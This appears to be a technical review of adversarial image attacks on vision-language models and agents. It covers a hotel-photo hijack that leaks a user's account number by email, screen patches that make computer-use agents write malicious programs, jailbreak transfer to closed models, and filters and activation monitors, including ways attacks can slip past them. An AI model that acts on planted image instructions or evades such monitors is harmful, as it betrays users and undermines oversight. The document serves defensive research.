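An input filter would find very little. The user's message is honest and the page describes hotels. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that the defences people deploy against planted instructions work on text and don't examine the pixels of an accompanying image. A filter that did examine them would find a picture of a hotel with no writing on it. The pixel values differ from the original image's by at most eight levels, and the filter doesn't have the original for comparison. At most, it might detect an unusual pattern of noise.

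The model then writes an email command containing the user's message, including the account number, instead of recommending a hotel. The assistant's software treats the command as an ordinary action and sends the email, which the user may never see. This makes a leak harder to notice than a fixed string, which *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) calls unsuitable for stealthy attacks because it doesn't answer the user's question.

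The clearest evidence of the attack is in the output, since choosing a hotel doesn't require emailing a stranger. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) suggests a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the proposed action. The checker never processes the image, so the image can't influence it directly. It would have more trouble detecting an image that gives the model a false belief, since that involves no suspicious action.

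The hijack must also leave evidence in the activations. Before the model writes the first token of the command, its final hidden state already has to favour that token over the start of a hotel recommendation. A monitor could in principle stop the answer at that point. But a monitor built for jailbreaks may miss the hijack. The detector of Jiang and colleagues, for example, relies on signs of refusal, and this conversation contains nothing to refuse. The assistant also often sends email for legitimate reasons. To catch the hijack, a monitor would have to detect that the model is about to do something unrelated to the request, or find some trace that hijacks have in common. Bailey and colleagues did not look for such a trace.

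### Hijacking agents that click and type

The hotel example assumes that the attack still works with a long web page and complicated software. Bailey and colleagues tested only short instructions, and their assistant was hypothetical. Their images also had no effect on a different model, BLIP-2. Later researchers have tested attacks on working agents, but they also had white-box access to the model when making the image.

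Aichberger and colleagues attacked agents that operate a Windows computer by looking at screenshots. They controlled a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post, and tuned it until the model wrote one of two complete malicious programs, 33 and 52 tokens long. A patch tuned on one screenshot always failed on others. A patch tuned on many combinations of tasks and screens worked on every new combination they tested when the model always chose its most probable token, and 75 to 90 per cent of the time with ordinary random sampling. The prompts were thousands of tokens long, so a long context is not much protection. The attack was less reliable when the agent had to find the post itself over several steps. It then succeeded on unfamiliar screens 67 per cent of the time for one program and 42 per cent for the other, again with the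 model always choosing its most probable token.

Web pages cause a further problem for the attacker. Many agents number the items on a page, and the model answers with something like "Click [21]". The next time the page loads, number 21 may be a different item. An image that always produces the same string will then make the agent click the wrong item. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, judged attacks by what the browser did, and the strongest earlier method succeeded only 17.4 per cent of the time on average.

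Their method rearranges the page many times during optimisation and changes the target to match, so that the picture makes the model name whichever number the attacker's item currently has. In the terms used above, B(c) depends on the page. The attacker still controls only one picture, such as a product thumbnail, much like the merchant or advertiser in the similar attack of *MIRAGE* (2026). Across 2,250 tasks and six vision-language models, the average success rate was 91.9 per cent. The resulting action is a click on a listed product, which is what a shopping assistant should produce. A checker that sees only the request and the click would have little reason to flag it, so the output reveals the attack less clearly than the stolen email does.

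## How many bits an image gives the attacker

Image hijacks controlled LLaVA's exact wording much better than 32 tokens of adversarial text did. One possible reason is that an image gives the attacker far more possible inputs to choose from than text does, which is the first premise of the argument for monitoring. We can measure this range of choice in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, so an attacker with B bits can choose among 2^B inputs.

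### Counting pixels and words

Qi and colleagues compared an image with 32 words of text, and the comparison is easier to follow in bits. A 224-by-224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. Choosing a word from a list of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so 32 words come to about 425 bits. The image has roughly 2,800 times as many bits as the text.

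An attacker who wants the image to look normal can't use all of its bits. At ε = 16/255, each pixel value can stay the same or move up or down by as many as 16 levels, which gives 33 choices, or about 5 bits. The table gives the totals, ignoring that values near black or white have slightly less room to change.

| Limit on the attacker | Choices per value | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any legal pixel values | 256 | 1,200,000 |
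| ε = 16/255 | 33 | 760,000 |
| ε = 8/255 | 17 | 620,000 |
| ε = 4/255 | 9 | 480,000 |
| ε = 2/255 | 5 | 350,000 |
| Patch of 60 by 60 pixels, any values | 256 | 86,000 |

Even at 2/255, the image has about 800 times as many bits as the 32 words. But an attacker can use more than 32 words. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, so a text of about 77,000 tokens can carry as many bits as the whole image, though the image needs far fewer positions. Many current models accept inputs of that length.

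The total number of bits is also a poor guide to whether an attack will work. Bailey and colleagues' fixed-string hijacks always failed at a perturbation limit of 2/255, which allows 350,000 bits, but succeeded 95 per cent of the time with a fixed 60-by-60-pixel patch, which allows 86,000. Both attacks had far more bits than the 58-character target string, which takes 464 bits at 8 bits per character.

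### Why small changes fail

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how often projected gradient descent made an image classifier err when it could change only a randomly chosen share of an image's values. On a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the success rate depended almost entirely on the share multiplied by ε, the most that any one value could change. An attacker who controlled half the values at ε = 8/255 would therefore do about as well as one who controlled all of them at 4/255.

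A simple linear model leads to the same rule. Suppose the network's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the attacker can move each value by at most ε. The best attack moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction helps, which changes the score by

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_m|)

where w_1 to w_m are the weights of the m values the attacker controls. Doubling ε doubles the change, and doubling m roughly doubles it too.

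Cutting the budget from 16/255 to 2/255 reduces the largest possible change in the score to an eighth, but leaves the attacker 46 per cent of the bits. The tighter limit on the score change is probably much of the reason the hijacks failed at 2/255. The attacker still had an enormous number of images to choose from, but all of them were too close to the original to move the model far enough.

The rule roughly fits the patch as well. A 60-by-60 patch covers about 7 per cent of the image, and a mid-grey pixel can move by about 127 levels. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of 9 levels across the whole image, and whole-image hijacks worked well at 8. By the same calculation, a 40-by-40 patch is equivalent to about 4 levels, but it never produced the string, while whole-image hijacks at 4 levels nearly always did. The rule may not carry over exactly, because Godfrey and colleagues changed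 scattered values instead of a solid block and counted any wrong label as a success. A linear model also becomes less accurate as the changes get larger.

### Controlling the activations directly

An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 categories, a choice that takes only about 10 bits to specify, so an attacker with 150,528 pixel values has far more control than the output requires. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, investigated whether this mismatch makes adversarial attacks possible. Language models are convenient for testing the idea because the experimenter can make the output larger by asking for a longer text.

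Fort used text models and let the attacker directly control the activations of the first few tokens in the prompt, just after the embedding layer. The attacker tuned these vectors to make the model write a random sequence of target tokens. An attack succeeded if the model wrote the target exactly while always choosing its most probable token. Fort tried longer and longer targets and estimated the length at which the success rate fell to 50 per cent.

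Counting bits gives a prediction for that length. It uses five quantities:

- d is the length of the vector that represents one token.
- p is the number of bits that store each number in the vector.
- V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- χ, the attack resistance, is the number of input bits the attacker must control to determine one bit of output.
- κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate for each input token whose vector they control.

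One vector gives the attacker dp bits. An output token is a choice among V possibilities, so it takes log₂ V bits, and κ tokens take κ log₂ V bits. Each output bit costs χ input bits, so χ κ log₂ V = dp. Rearranging gives

κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

Suppose a model represents each token as a vector of d = 512 numbers, stores each number in p = 16 bits, and has a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens. One vector then contains 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and specifying one output token takes log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. If an attacker must control χ = 20 bits of the vector for each bit of output, then κ = 8,192 / (20 × 15.6), which means that controlling one token's vector lets the attacker dictate about 26 tokens of output.

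With χ = 1, the same vector would control 525 tokens. No attack could do better on arbitrary targets, because 8,192 bits can encode at most 2^8192 different texts. χ measures how far below this limit an attack falls.

The formula extends to attackers who control several tokens, or only part of each vector. If the attacker controls a fraction f of the numbers in the vectors of a tokens, and the same change has to produce n different targets in n different prompts, the longest target is

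t_max = κfa / n

Fort tried twelve combinations of a, f and n on the model Pythia-1.4B, and the results lay close to a straight line with κ at about 128. For example, an attacker who controls half the numbers in four tokens' vectors should be able to dictate about 257 tokens for one prompt, or about 128 for each of two prompts. This is good evidence that the amount of control matters, since it made little difference whether the attacker gained it from extra tokens or from a larger part of each vector.

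### How constant is the exchange rate?

Fort repeated the measurements on eight models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
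| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |

According to the paper's summary, χ is remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25. The Pythia models fit this fairly well, considering that the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. The other three models are all above that range. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same dimension, but κ is three times as high for Pythia-1.4B. Dimension clearly matters, but how developers train a model seems to matter too.

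Fort also compared attacks on activations with attacks on text. In the text attack on Pythia-70M, the attacker replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token prompt, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. Forcing one output token took about 8 replaced tokens, while controlling a single token's activation vector let the attacker dictate 24 output tokens. Per token controlled, the activation attack was about 200 times stronger.

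Measured per bit of input, the gap between the two attacks is much smaller, and it favors text. The text attack needed about 8.3 bits of input for each bit of output and the activation attack needed 21.7, so a bit of text controlled about 2.6 times as much output as a bit of activations. Fort considers this a close match, given how different the attacks are and how simple the theory is.

The match is only approximate, however. Fort suspects that models don't use the full 16 bits of each number. If Pythia-70M effectively used only 6 bits, χ for activations would fall to about 8, the same as for the text attack. The text search also visited each position only once, so a better search might force the same output with fewer tokens. Finally, the comparison covers only one very small model.

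The attack also worked when other tokens separated the controlled vector from the target, which matters for images because a user's question often comes after the picture. On the same model, adding up to 100 random tokens in between made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, an attacker could still use one vector to determine about 8 tokens.

### A later test on larger models

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, did a similar experiment, but to find out how far text can be compressed. They kept the model's weights fixed, placed one new vector in front of a text, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. They counted a text length as reproducible if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one.

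A single vector was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The model can already predict much of a book's text, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Each vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by a similar amount for books and random words. An attacker therefore needs less control to dictate natural sentences than to dictate Fort's random tokens.

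The linear law held fairly well. Sixteen vectors let the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for a single vector. The Pythia results also resemble Fort's, including the odd finding that the 2.8-billion-parameter model does worse than the 1.4-billion one.

The exchange rate was less stable. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same length, but on random words the vector added about 295 correct tokens for Llama and 144 for Pythia. The models split words into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that χ is about half as large for Llama, the newer model. Kuratov and colleagues found that newer models generally used more of the vector's theoretical capacity, which they attribute to better pre-training. If so, better models may be easier to control through their activations, although none of these experiments tested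 whether a model would produce something it had learned to refuse.

### Capacity, continuity and ease of search

The idea that images give an attacker more room combines three properties. Capacity is the number of different inputs available. Continuity means the attacker can change the input in steps small enough for a gradient to predict their effect. Ease of optimisation is how little computation a given search method needs to find an input that works, and it can improve when someone invents a better method.

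When Qi and colleagues replaced an image with 32 tokens of text, the attacker lost continuity and nearly all of the bits, and had to use a slower search. Because all three changed at once, the weaker result for text is not good evidence that continuity was the deciding factor.

Fort's comparison suggests that the amount of input an attacker controls matters, as well as whether that input is continuous. At about 8 input tokens for each output token, 32 tokens of adversarial text would force only about 4 random tokens of output, while 256 would force about 31. Those rates come from a tiny model, but they fit the finding of Geiping and colleagues that 256 tokens of text could make a LLaMA-2 model write a chosen series of random numbers. Fort concludes that splitting text into tokens is a strong defence because it greatly reduces the space an attacker can search. The same reasoning would apply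 to models that turn images into discrete tokens.

The formula is much less reliable for pixels. An image at 2/255 has 350,000 bits, so with χ at 20 it should determine more than 1,000 tokens, but in practice it couldn't make the model write one short sentence. Fort let the attacker change the vectors by any amount and left attacks with a size limit for future work. Pixels also have to pass through an image encoder, which may be unable to produce the vectors the attacker wants, and a hijack has to work with prompts the attacker hasn't seen.

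Jailbreaks depend even less on capacity, because many different answers count as success. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so Bailey and colleagues' 32-token text attack had about 480 bits. It jailbroke the model on 82 per cent of requests. The image attack at 2/255 had about 700 times as many bits but succeeded on 8 per cent. The first premise therefore holds best for attacks that need exact output.

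A jailbreak doesn't need most of an image's bits. The attacker can use the rest to meet other requirements, such as making one image work for many requests or keeping a photograph looking normal. Lowering a monitor's score would be one more. The bit count gives no reason to think an image would have too few bits for this, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent would find an image that meets all the requirements at once.

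## Why optimised images rarely work on other models

An attacker who doesn't have the weights of a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, can tune an image on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one. In 2023, researchers had good reason to expect this to work. Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and a text attack that Zou and colleagues tuned on open models had jailbroken GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

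Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found that an image tuned to jailbreak one model almost never worked on another. This is the main limit on the threat from adversarial images, because most people who want to attack a commercial model don't have its weights.

### Over 40 models and almost no transfer

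Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of models built from different combinations of vision encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could test whether images transferred more easily between models that shared a component. They tuned each image to make a model give useful answers to harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers on how harmful they were and how much they would help the person asking, so an answer that was only insulting would score low.

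The first experiments optimised images against 30 models, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke its own model in under 500 steps of gradient descent, and models with safety training took about as long as models without it. On other models, the optimised images did little or no better than unoptimised ones. Results were no better when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, or when the starting image or the set of harmful requests was changed.

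Attackers often try to improve transfer by tuning an image on several models at once, known as an ensemble, hoping to find a weakness that all models share. Bailey and colleagues tried this with two models, without success. Schaeffer and colleagues used three ensembles of eight models each. For each ensemble, a single image jailbroke all eight models, even on new requests, and needed about as many steps as an image tuned on one model. But it failed on every model outside the ensemble.

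The ease of breaking eight models at once fits the bit counts in the previous section, which suggest that a jailbreak uses only a small part of an image's capacity. The image may have had enough room to exploit each model's quirks separately, without the attacker having to find a weakness they all share. This is also a bad sign for monitors, since an attacker who can jailbreak eight models with one image might also be able to jailbreak one model and evade its monitor.

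### When the models are nearly the same

To find out when transfer does occur, the group tested models that were almost copies of each other. The models started with the same encoder, language model and initial values for the connector between the two, and differed in one detail of training. The image scored about 87.5 per cent on the model it was tuned on. The table gives approximate scores on the others.

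| Target model | Score without the attack | Score with the transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Same training plus extra data (three models) | 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through the data instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| Same start, but training in two stages instead of one | – | No transfer |

In two-stage training, developers first train only the connector, then the connector and the language model together. In one-stage training, they train both together from the start. Prismatic's developers had found that the two procedures produce equally good models, so two models can start from the same point and become equally capable without sharing this weakness. Continued training had a more gradual effect, with the image working best on copies trained for an extra quarter or half of a pass through the data and less well on those trained for longer.

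The group then optimised images on ensembles of these near-copies and tested them on a near-copy outside the ensemble. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew from one model to two and then eight, and with eight the scores were close to the maximum. Even the eight-model image had no effect on the two-stage model, which was again the exception. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that transfer requires "highly similar" models, but they have no mathematical definition of the term, so neither an attacker nor a defender can use it to tell in advance whether two models are similar enough.

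They also stress that transferable image jailbreaks may still exist. The models they tested were all open and mostly from one suite. A failed attack may also only mean that the method was weak, as Carlini and colleagues showed for text.

### Same answers, different vectors

A follow-up study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), tries to explain why text jailbreaks transfer between models when image jailbreaks don't. It distinguishes attacks on the data a model receives from attacks on the model's representation of that data, meaning the vectors it computes. An attack on the data can work on many models. But models that do the same task may use very different vectors, so an attack on the representation tends to fail on any model that arranges its vectors differently.

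The simplest example is a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and then uses a list of weights w to turn that vector into a single number:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network stores the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) instead, where Q is an invertible matrix, and uses the weights Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every x, including one an attacker has altered. But if the attacker adds the same vector δ directly to each network's representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), which is usually different.

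For instance, suppose each vector contains two numbers and the first network outputs the first. The second network stores the same two numbers in reverse order and outputs the second. Adding 1 to the first number in each network's vector raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second network's output.

With longer vectors, a mismatch is almost certain if Q is a random rotation. Half of the time, the attack that has the largest effect on the first network for its size has an effect in the wrong direction on the second network. Its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√H, where H is the length of the vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, H is 4,096, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent.

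Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects a vision-language model much as a change to its representation would. Each model's connector may arrange image vectors differently, so an image that produces harmful vectors in one model may produce harmless ones in another. This would also explain why sharing an encoder or a language model wasn't enough for images to transfer.

The researchers tested the idea on three kinds of model. The first was ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting values. Changes to the pixels transferred between them with little loss. Changes to the internal vectors mostly didn't transfer, although changes at the first layer sometimes did. For text models, the researchers tuned 80 vectors and placed them in front of the prompt. These could jailbreak the model they were made for, but rarely had any effect on other models with vectors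 of the same length.

In the third test, the group attacked 16 Prismatic models with text instead of images. They tuned a string of text on two models at a time and tried it on the other 14, where it sometimes succeeded on every request. They also report that images can transfer between vision-language models if the connectors' output vectors are arranged similarly enough. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, because it still uses image attacks and varies the similarity of the representations.

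The explanation has gaps. An attacker changes an image's pixels, which every vision-language model receives as input. By the equations above, an image attack should transfer perfectly between two models that respond identically to every image. Treating an image as a change to the representation is therefore an analogy that the mathematics doesn't establish. The random rotation is also an idealisation, since real models often share training data and whole components.

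The comparison with text is also imperfect, because text attacks transfer unevenly. A single string could succeed on every request with one model and on none with another, and it tended to do better on models from the same language-model family. The 80 tuned vectors also differ from text because they can take any value. This makes them easier to fit closely to one model's quirks, which may account for some of the failures. The biggest difficulty is that some adversarial images do transfer widely when the attacker wants something other than a jailbreak.

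### Changing what a model says it sees

Some papers on transfer count an attack as a success when the model misdescribes a picture, for example by calling a dog a bus. Others count it as a success when the model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse. A high success rate at causing misdescriptions is poor evidence that an attack will make a model comply with harmful requests.

The latest results on misdescription come from tests in August 2026, reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers altered photographs by up to 16 levels out of 255 so that models would describe a different, randomly chosen photograph. They tuned the changes on five openly available models and tested 1,000 pairs of photographs on each commercial model.

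The attack succeeded 75.6 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 per cent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rates on GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol were 55.7, 59.6 and 61.4 per cent. The average over the five models was 66.7 per cent.

An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o gave a score of at least 0.5 for the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target photograph. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that the two descriptions share a main subject. The attacker didn't control the wording, and the model was asked only to describe the image in no more than 25 words. The threshold is still too high for an attack to pass by chance. Two older attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on each of six slightly earlier commercial models.

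*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) reported attack success rates of 44.5 per cent on GPT-5.4, 76.8 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash, using nearly the same definition of success. Turning on the models' reasoning modes changed these rates by less than three percentage points. The researchers suggest that the attack acts on visual perception before reasoning begins, so further reasoning can't correct the error.

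Jia and colleagues reached 67.2 per cent on GPT-5.4. Both groups also tested an earlier method on that model and each got about 38 per cent, so the improvement is probably real. Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. Jia and colleagues had less success on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5 and less on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8, but more on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Tuning images on several models at once matters a great deal for this goal. When Yuan and colleagues used one vision encoder instead of three, the success rate fell to 6 per cent on GPT-5.4, 23 per cent on Claude and 14 per cent on Gemini. For jailbreaks, however, Schaeffer and colleagues found that tuning images on eight models instead of one did not make them work better on other models, unless the models were near-copies of each other.

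Images altered to make one model see a different object can probably fool other models because vision models learn to recognise many of the same things. An altered photograph can contain faint features of a bus that several encoders respond to, and a closed model's encoder may well respond to them too. A jailbreak has to do something other than make a model see an object, since even a perfect picture of a bus wouldn't make it explain how to commit fraud. If that is right, whether an attack works on other models depends mainly on whether it uses features that many models share or quirks of one model, rather than on whether it uses text or images.

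Making a model misdescribe an image can still do harm. A shopping assistant could buy the wrong product, or a moderation system could let through a picture it should block. A monitor trained to recognise jailbreaks would probably miss such an attack, as with most image hijacks.

### Getting a closed model to comply

There is less evidence on harmful compliance. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) describes poor transfer as a common limitation of optimised jailbreaks and notes that earlier tests used closely related models. One study tested only models from the LLaVA family, and two others relied on the target having the same vision encoder as the model the image was optimised on.

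In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) used gradients to tune images on the open model Qwen-VL, with changes of up to 32 levels, and then tested them on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reported results are inconsistent. The main text gives success rates of 52.0, 39.6 and 54.8 per cent, while a table in the appendix gives averages of 17.0, 29.6 and 34.8 per cent.

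The lower figures are more credible because they match the individual results in the same table. These results vary widely, and on Gemini they range from 11.4 to 58.7 per cent depending on the set of harmful requests. Images made with Qi and colleagues' earlier method averaged between 6 and 12 per cent, so the new images seem to transfer better. However, the table has no figures for ordinary images, and the models might have answered some of the requests anyway.

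The same paper includes an example of poor transfer between open models. Li and colleagues tested ready-made images from an earlier attack, BAP, with a large set of harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 46 per cent of the time, but Qwen-VL did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

For newer commercial models, the broadest results come from *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 47,524 attacks made with open models. The researchers tried a sample of 1,100 attacks per method on six closed models, and the table gives the success rates as percentages. BAP is the method in this collection that tunes an image by gradient, but it also rewrites the text of the request. The other three methods in the table put the harmful request into the picture as text, for example in a flowchart.

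| Model | BAP (tuned image and rewritten text) | MML (text in image) | FC Attack (text in image) | CS-DJ (text in image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1 | 84.6 | 71.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 56.2 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6 | 2.8 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.7 | 14.6 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 66.2 |

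The BAP column is weak evidence that tuned images transfer, because the results don't separate the image's effect from the text's. The jump from 8 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 to 44 per cent on Opus 4.7 could come entirely from the text. An automated classifier judged all the answers, and Gallivanone and colleagues note that recent models seldom comply fully and more often include some harmful content in a longer, mostly harmless answer. They recommend using the rates to compare models and attacks, not as absolute measures of harm.

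Even so, CS-DJ beat BAP on every model, by between 28 and 70 percentage points. Someone who wants a closed model to break its rules can apparently do better by writing the request into a picture than by tuning the pixels. This also helps a defender, because a filter can look for the harmful request in the image.

Rashid and colleagues developed an attack that spreads harmful content over several optimised images, and tested it on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report up to 44 per cent higher transfer success than existing methods. The figure measures improvement over those methods, not a success rate. In their hardest setting, the attacker can also send the target up to 500 queries, so the result doesn't show how well an image would work on a model the attacker had never queried.

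### Which defenders face a white-box attacker

The second premise of the argument for monitoring, that an attacker can use gradients to optimise an image, holds only if the attacker has the model's weights or a close substitute for the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company that uses one in a chatbot or an agent is exposed to white-box attacks. (Monitoring can't stop a person who runs the model on their own computer, because they can switch off the monitor and retrain the model to stop refusing.) The developer of a closed model is exposed to the same attacks if its weights leak, and may not know about the leak.

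A company that privately fine-tunes an open model is not much safer. An attacker can download the original, make several variants and optimise one image against all of them. The results with eight near-copies suggest this could work very well if the company's changes are small. More extensive training might prevent this, as it did for the two-stage model, but the company would have to test that on its own model.

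Developers face a weaker threat if they keep their weights secret and their models aren't closely related to an open one. An attacker can often make these models misdescribe a picture. But there is no good evidence that a tuned image alone can reliably make current closed models comply with harmful requests, and no one tried to dictate a closed model's exact words in the 2026 tests. If the developer also monitors activations, the image would have to evade a monitor that the attacker can't inspect.

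This protection may not last. Yuan and colleagues' misdescription attack succeeded 45 to 77 per cent of the time on commercial models. They also ran four older attacks of the same kind on those models, and none succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time. All the attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, so the higher success rates came from better methods. Jailbreak images may be harder to improve in this way, but the failures of 2024 don't prove that it can't be done.

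## Filters that inspect the image before the model sees it

Input filters have advantages that are missing from the argument for monitoring activations. A filter doesn't need the protected model's weights, so a company that rents access to a closed model can run one, and the same filter can protect several models. A filter that changes pixel values may also break an attack without recognising it, because the attacker fits thousands of those values to one model.

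Some filters alter the image to try to destroy the attack. Others compare several versions of the input or use a classifier trained to recognise harmful content.

### Altering the image

The defences that need the least computation add random noise to the pixels or save the picture as a compressed JPEG, which discards fine detail. Both leave an ordinary photograph recognisable. Bailey and colleagues tried both defences on images that made LLaVA write a fixed string. They added a random amount to every pixel value, gradually raising the limit on that amount, and separately compressed the images at lower and lower quality. Images with a larger perturbation budget withstood more noise. The moving patches described earlier withstood high levels of both noise and compression.

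The researchers call this test preliminary, and it used only a few prompts. But they hadn't tuned any of the images to survive a filter. An attacker who expects noise or compression could apply it while optimising an image, so that only versions that survive it score well.

Diffusion purification is more thorough. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in stages. DiffPure, the version that Qi and colleagues tested, first blends the image x_0 with random noise η:

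x_t = √α_t x_0 + √(1−α_t) η

If the weight on the noise, √(1−α_t), is 0.5, the weight on the image is √0.75, or about 0.87. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in the lost detail based on what it has learned about ordinary pictures, so the attacker's pattern should disappear along with the noise.

The table gives the percentage of MiniGPT-4's continuations that were toxic on the same test as before. With a benign image and no filter, 34.8% were toxic.

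| Adversarial image | No filter | Noise weight 0.25 | Noise weight 0.5 | Noise weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| Unconstrained | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

DiffPure brought the unconstrained image slightly below the benign level at all three settings. But the image with the smallest perturbation budget, which should have been the easiest to clean, stayed at 48 to 50 per cent at two of them.

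The attack may not have caused all of that remainder. At those two settings, identity attacks fell from 8.4 per cent to 4.0 and 3.5, not far above the 2.7 per cent for the benign image, while profanity hardly changed. Identity was the main subject of the 66 sentences used to make the adversarial image, so the purifier seems to have removed most of their specific influence. The purified image may have encouraged profanity for some other reason. Qi and colleagues don't report results for a purified benign image, which would have helped settle this. They also warn that DiffPure may fail against an adaptive attack.

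Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had less success with purification. They denoised images from the same attack, but many harmful requests still succeeded, so a defender shouldn't assume that a cleaned image is safe. The two results don't directly conflict, because this study counted compliance with harmful requests instead of toxic continuations and used a different diffusion model.

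### Comparing versions of an input

Xu and colleagues built a filter, CIDER, that uses denoising to detect attacks. It relies on the idea that a jailbreak image carries some harmful meaning, which makes it more similar to a harmful request than an ordinary picture is. CIDER turns the user's text and the image into vectors and measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It then denoises the image for 350 steps and measures the similarity again every 50 steps. If the similarity drops by more than a set threshold at any of these points, CIDER refuses the request.

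CIDER detected about 80 per cent of the attacks and added about one second per input. It cut the attack success rate from 60 per cent to zero on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57 to 9 per cent on MiniGPT-4. The 800 test inputs appear to combine 160 harmful requests with only five adversarial images, but CIDER also detected 94 per cent of inputs made with a different optimisation attack.

Models protected by CIDER did about 30 per cent worse on ordinary tasks, even though Xu and colleagues had set the threshold to let 95 per cent of clean images through. They blame CIDER's policy of refusing outright, but that doesn't explain why it flagged so many clean images. A likelier reason is that they set the threshold using clean photographs paired with unrelated harmful requests. A normal question is about the picture, so smoothing away detail can make the picture less similar to the question even when there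 is no attack.

CIDER also depends on the user's text being harmful. In the earlier example of a hotel photograph that makes an assistant leak a bank account number, the user's message is innocent, so CIDER has no harmful request to compare with the photograph.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, used the fragility of attacks directly. Their detector makes altered copies of the input and checks whether the model's answers agree. For images, the alterations include flipping, rotating, cropping, blurring and masking part of the picture. The detector works as follows:

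1. Make several altered copies, usually between four and eight.
2. Get the protected model's answer to each copy and convert the answers into vectors.
3. For each answer, list its cosine similarity to every answer, including itself, and rescale the list to add up to 1. Call the list for answer i Q_i.
4. Compare each pair of lists with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Q_i ‖ Q_j) = Σ Q_i(k) log(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k)), summed over all answers k. It is zero when the lists are identical.
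5. Flag the input if any divergence reaches a threshold, which was 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4.

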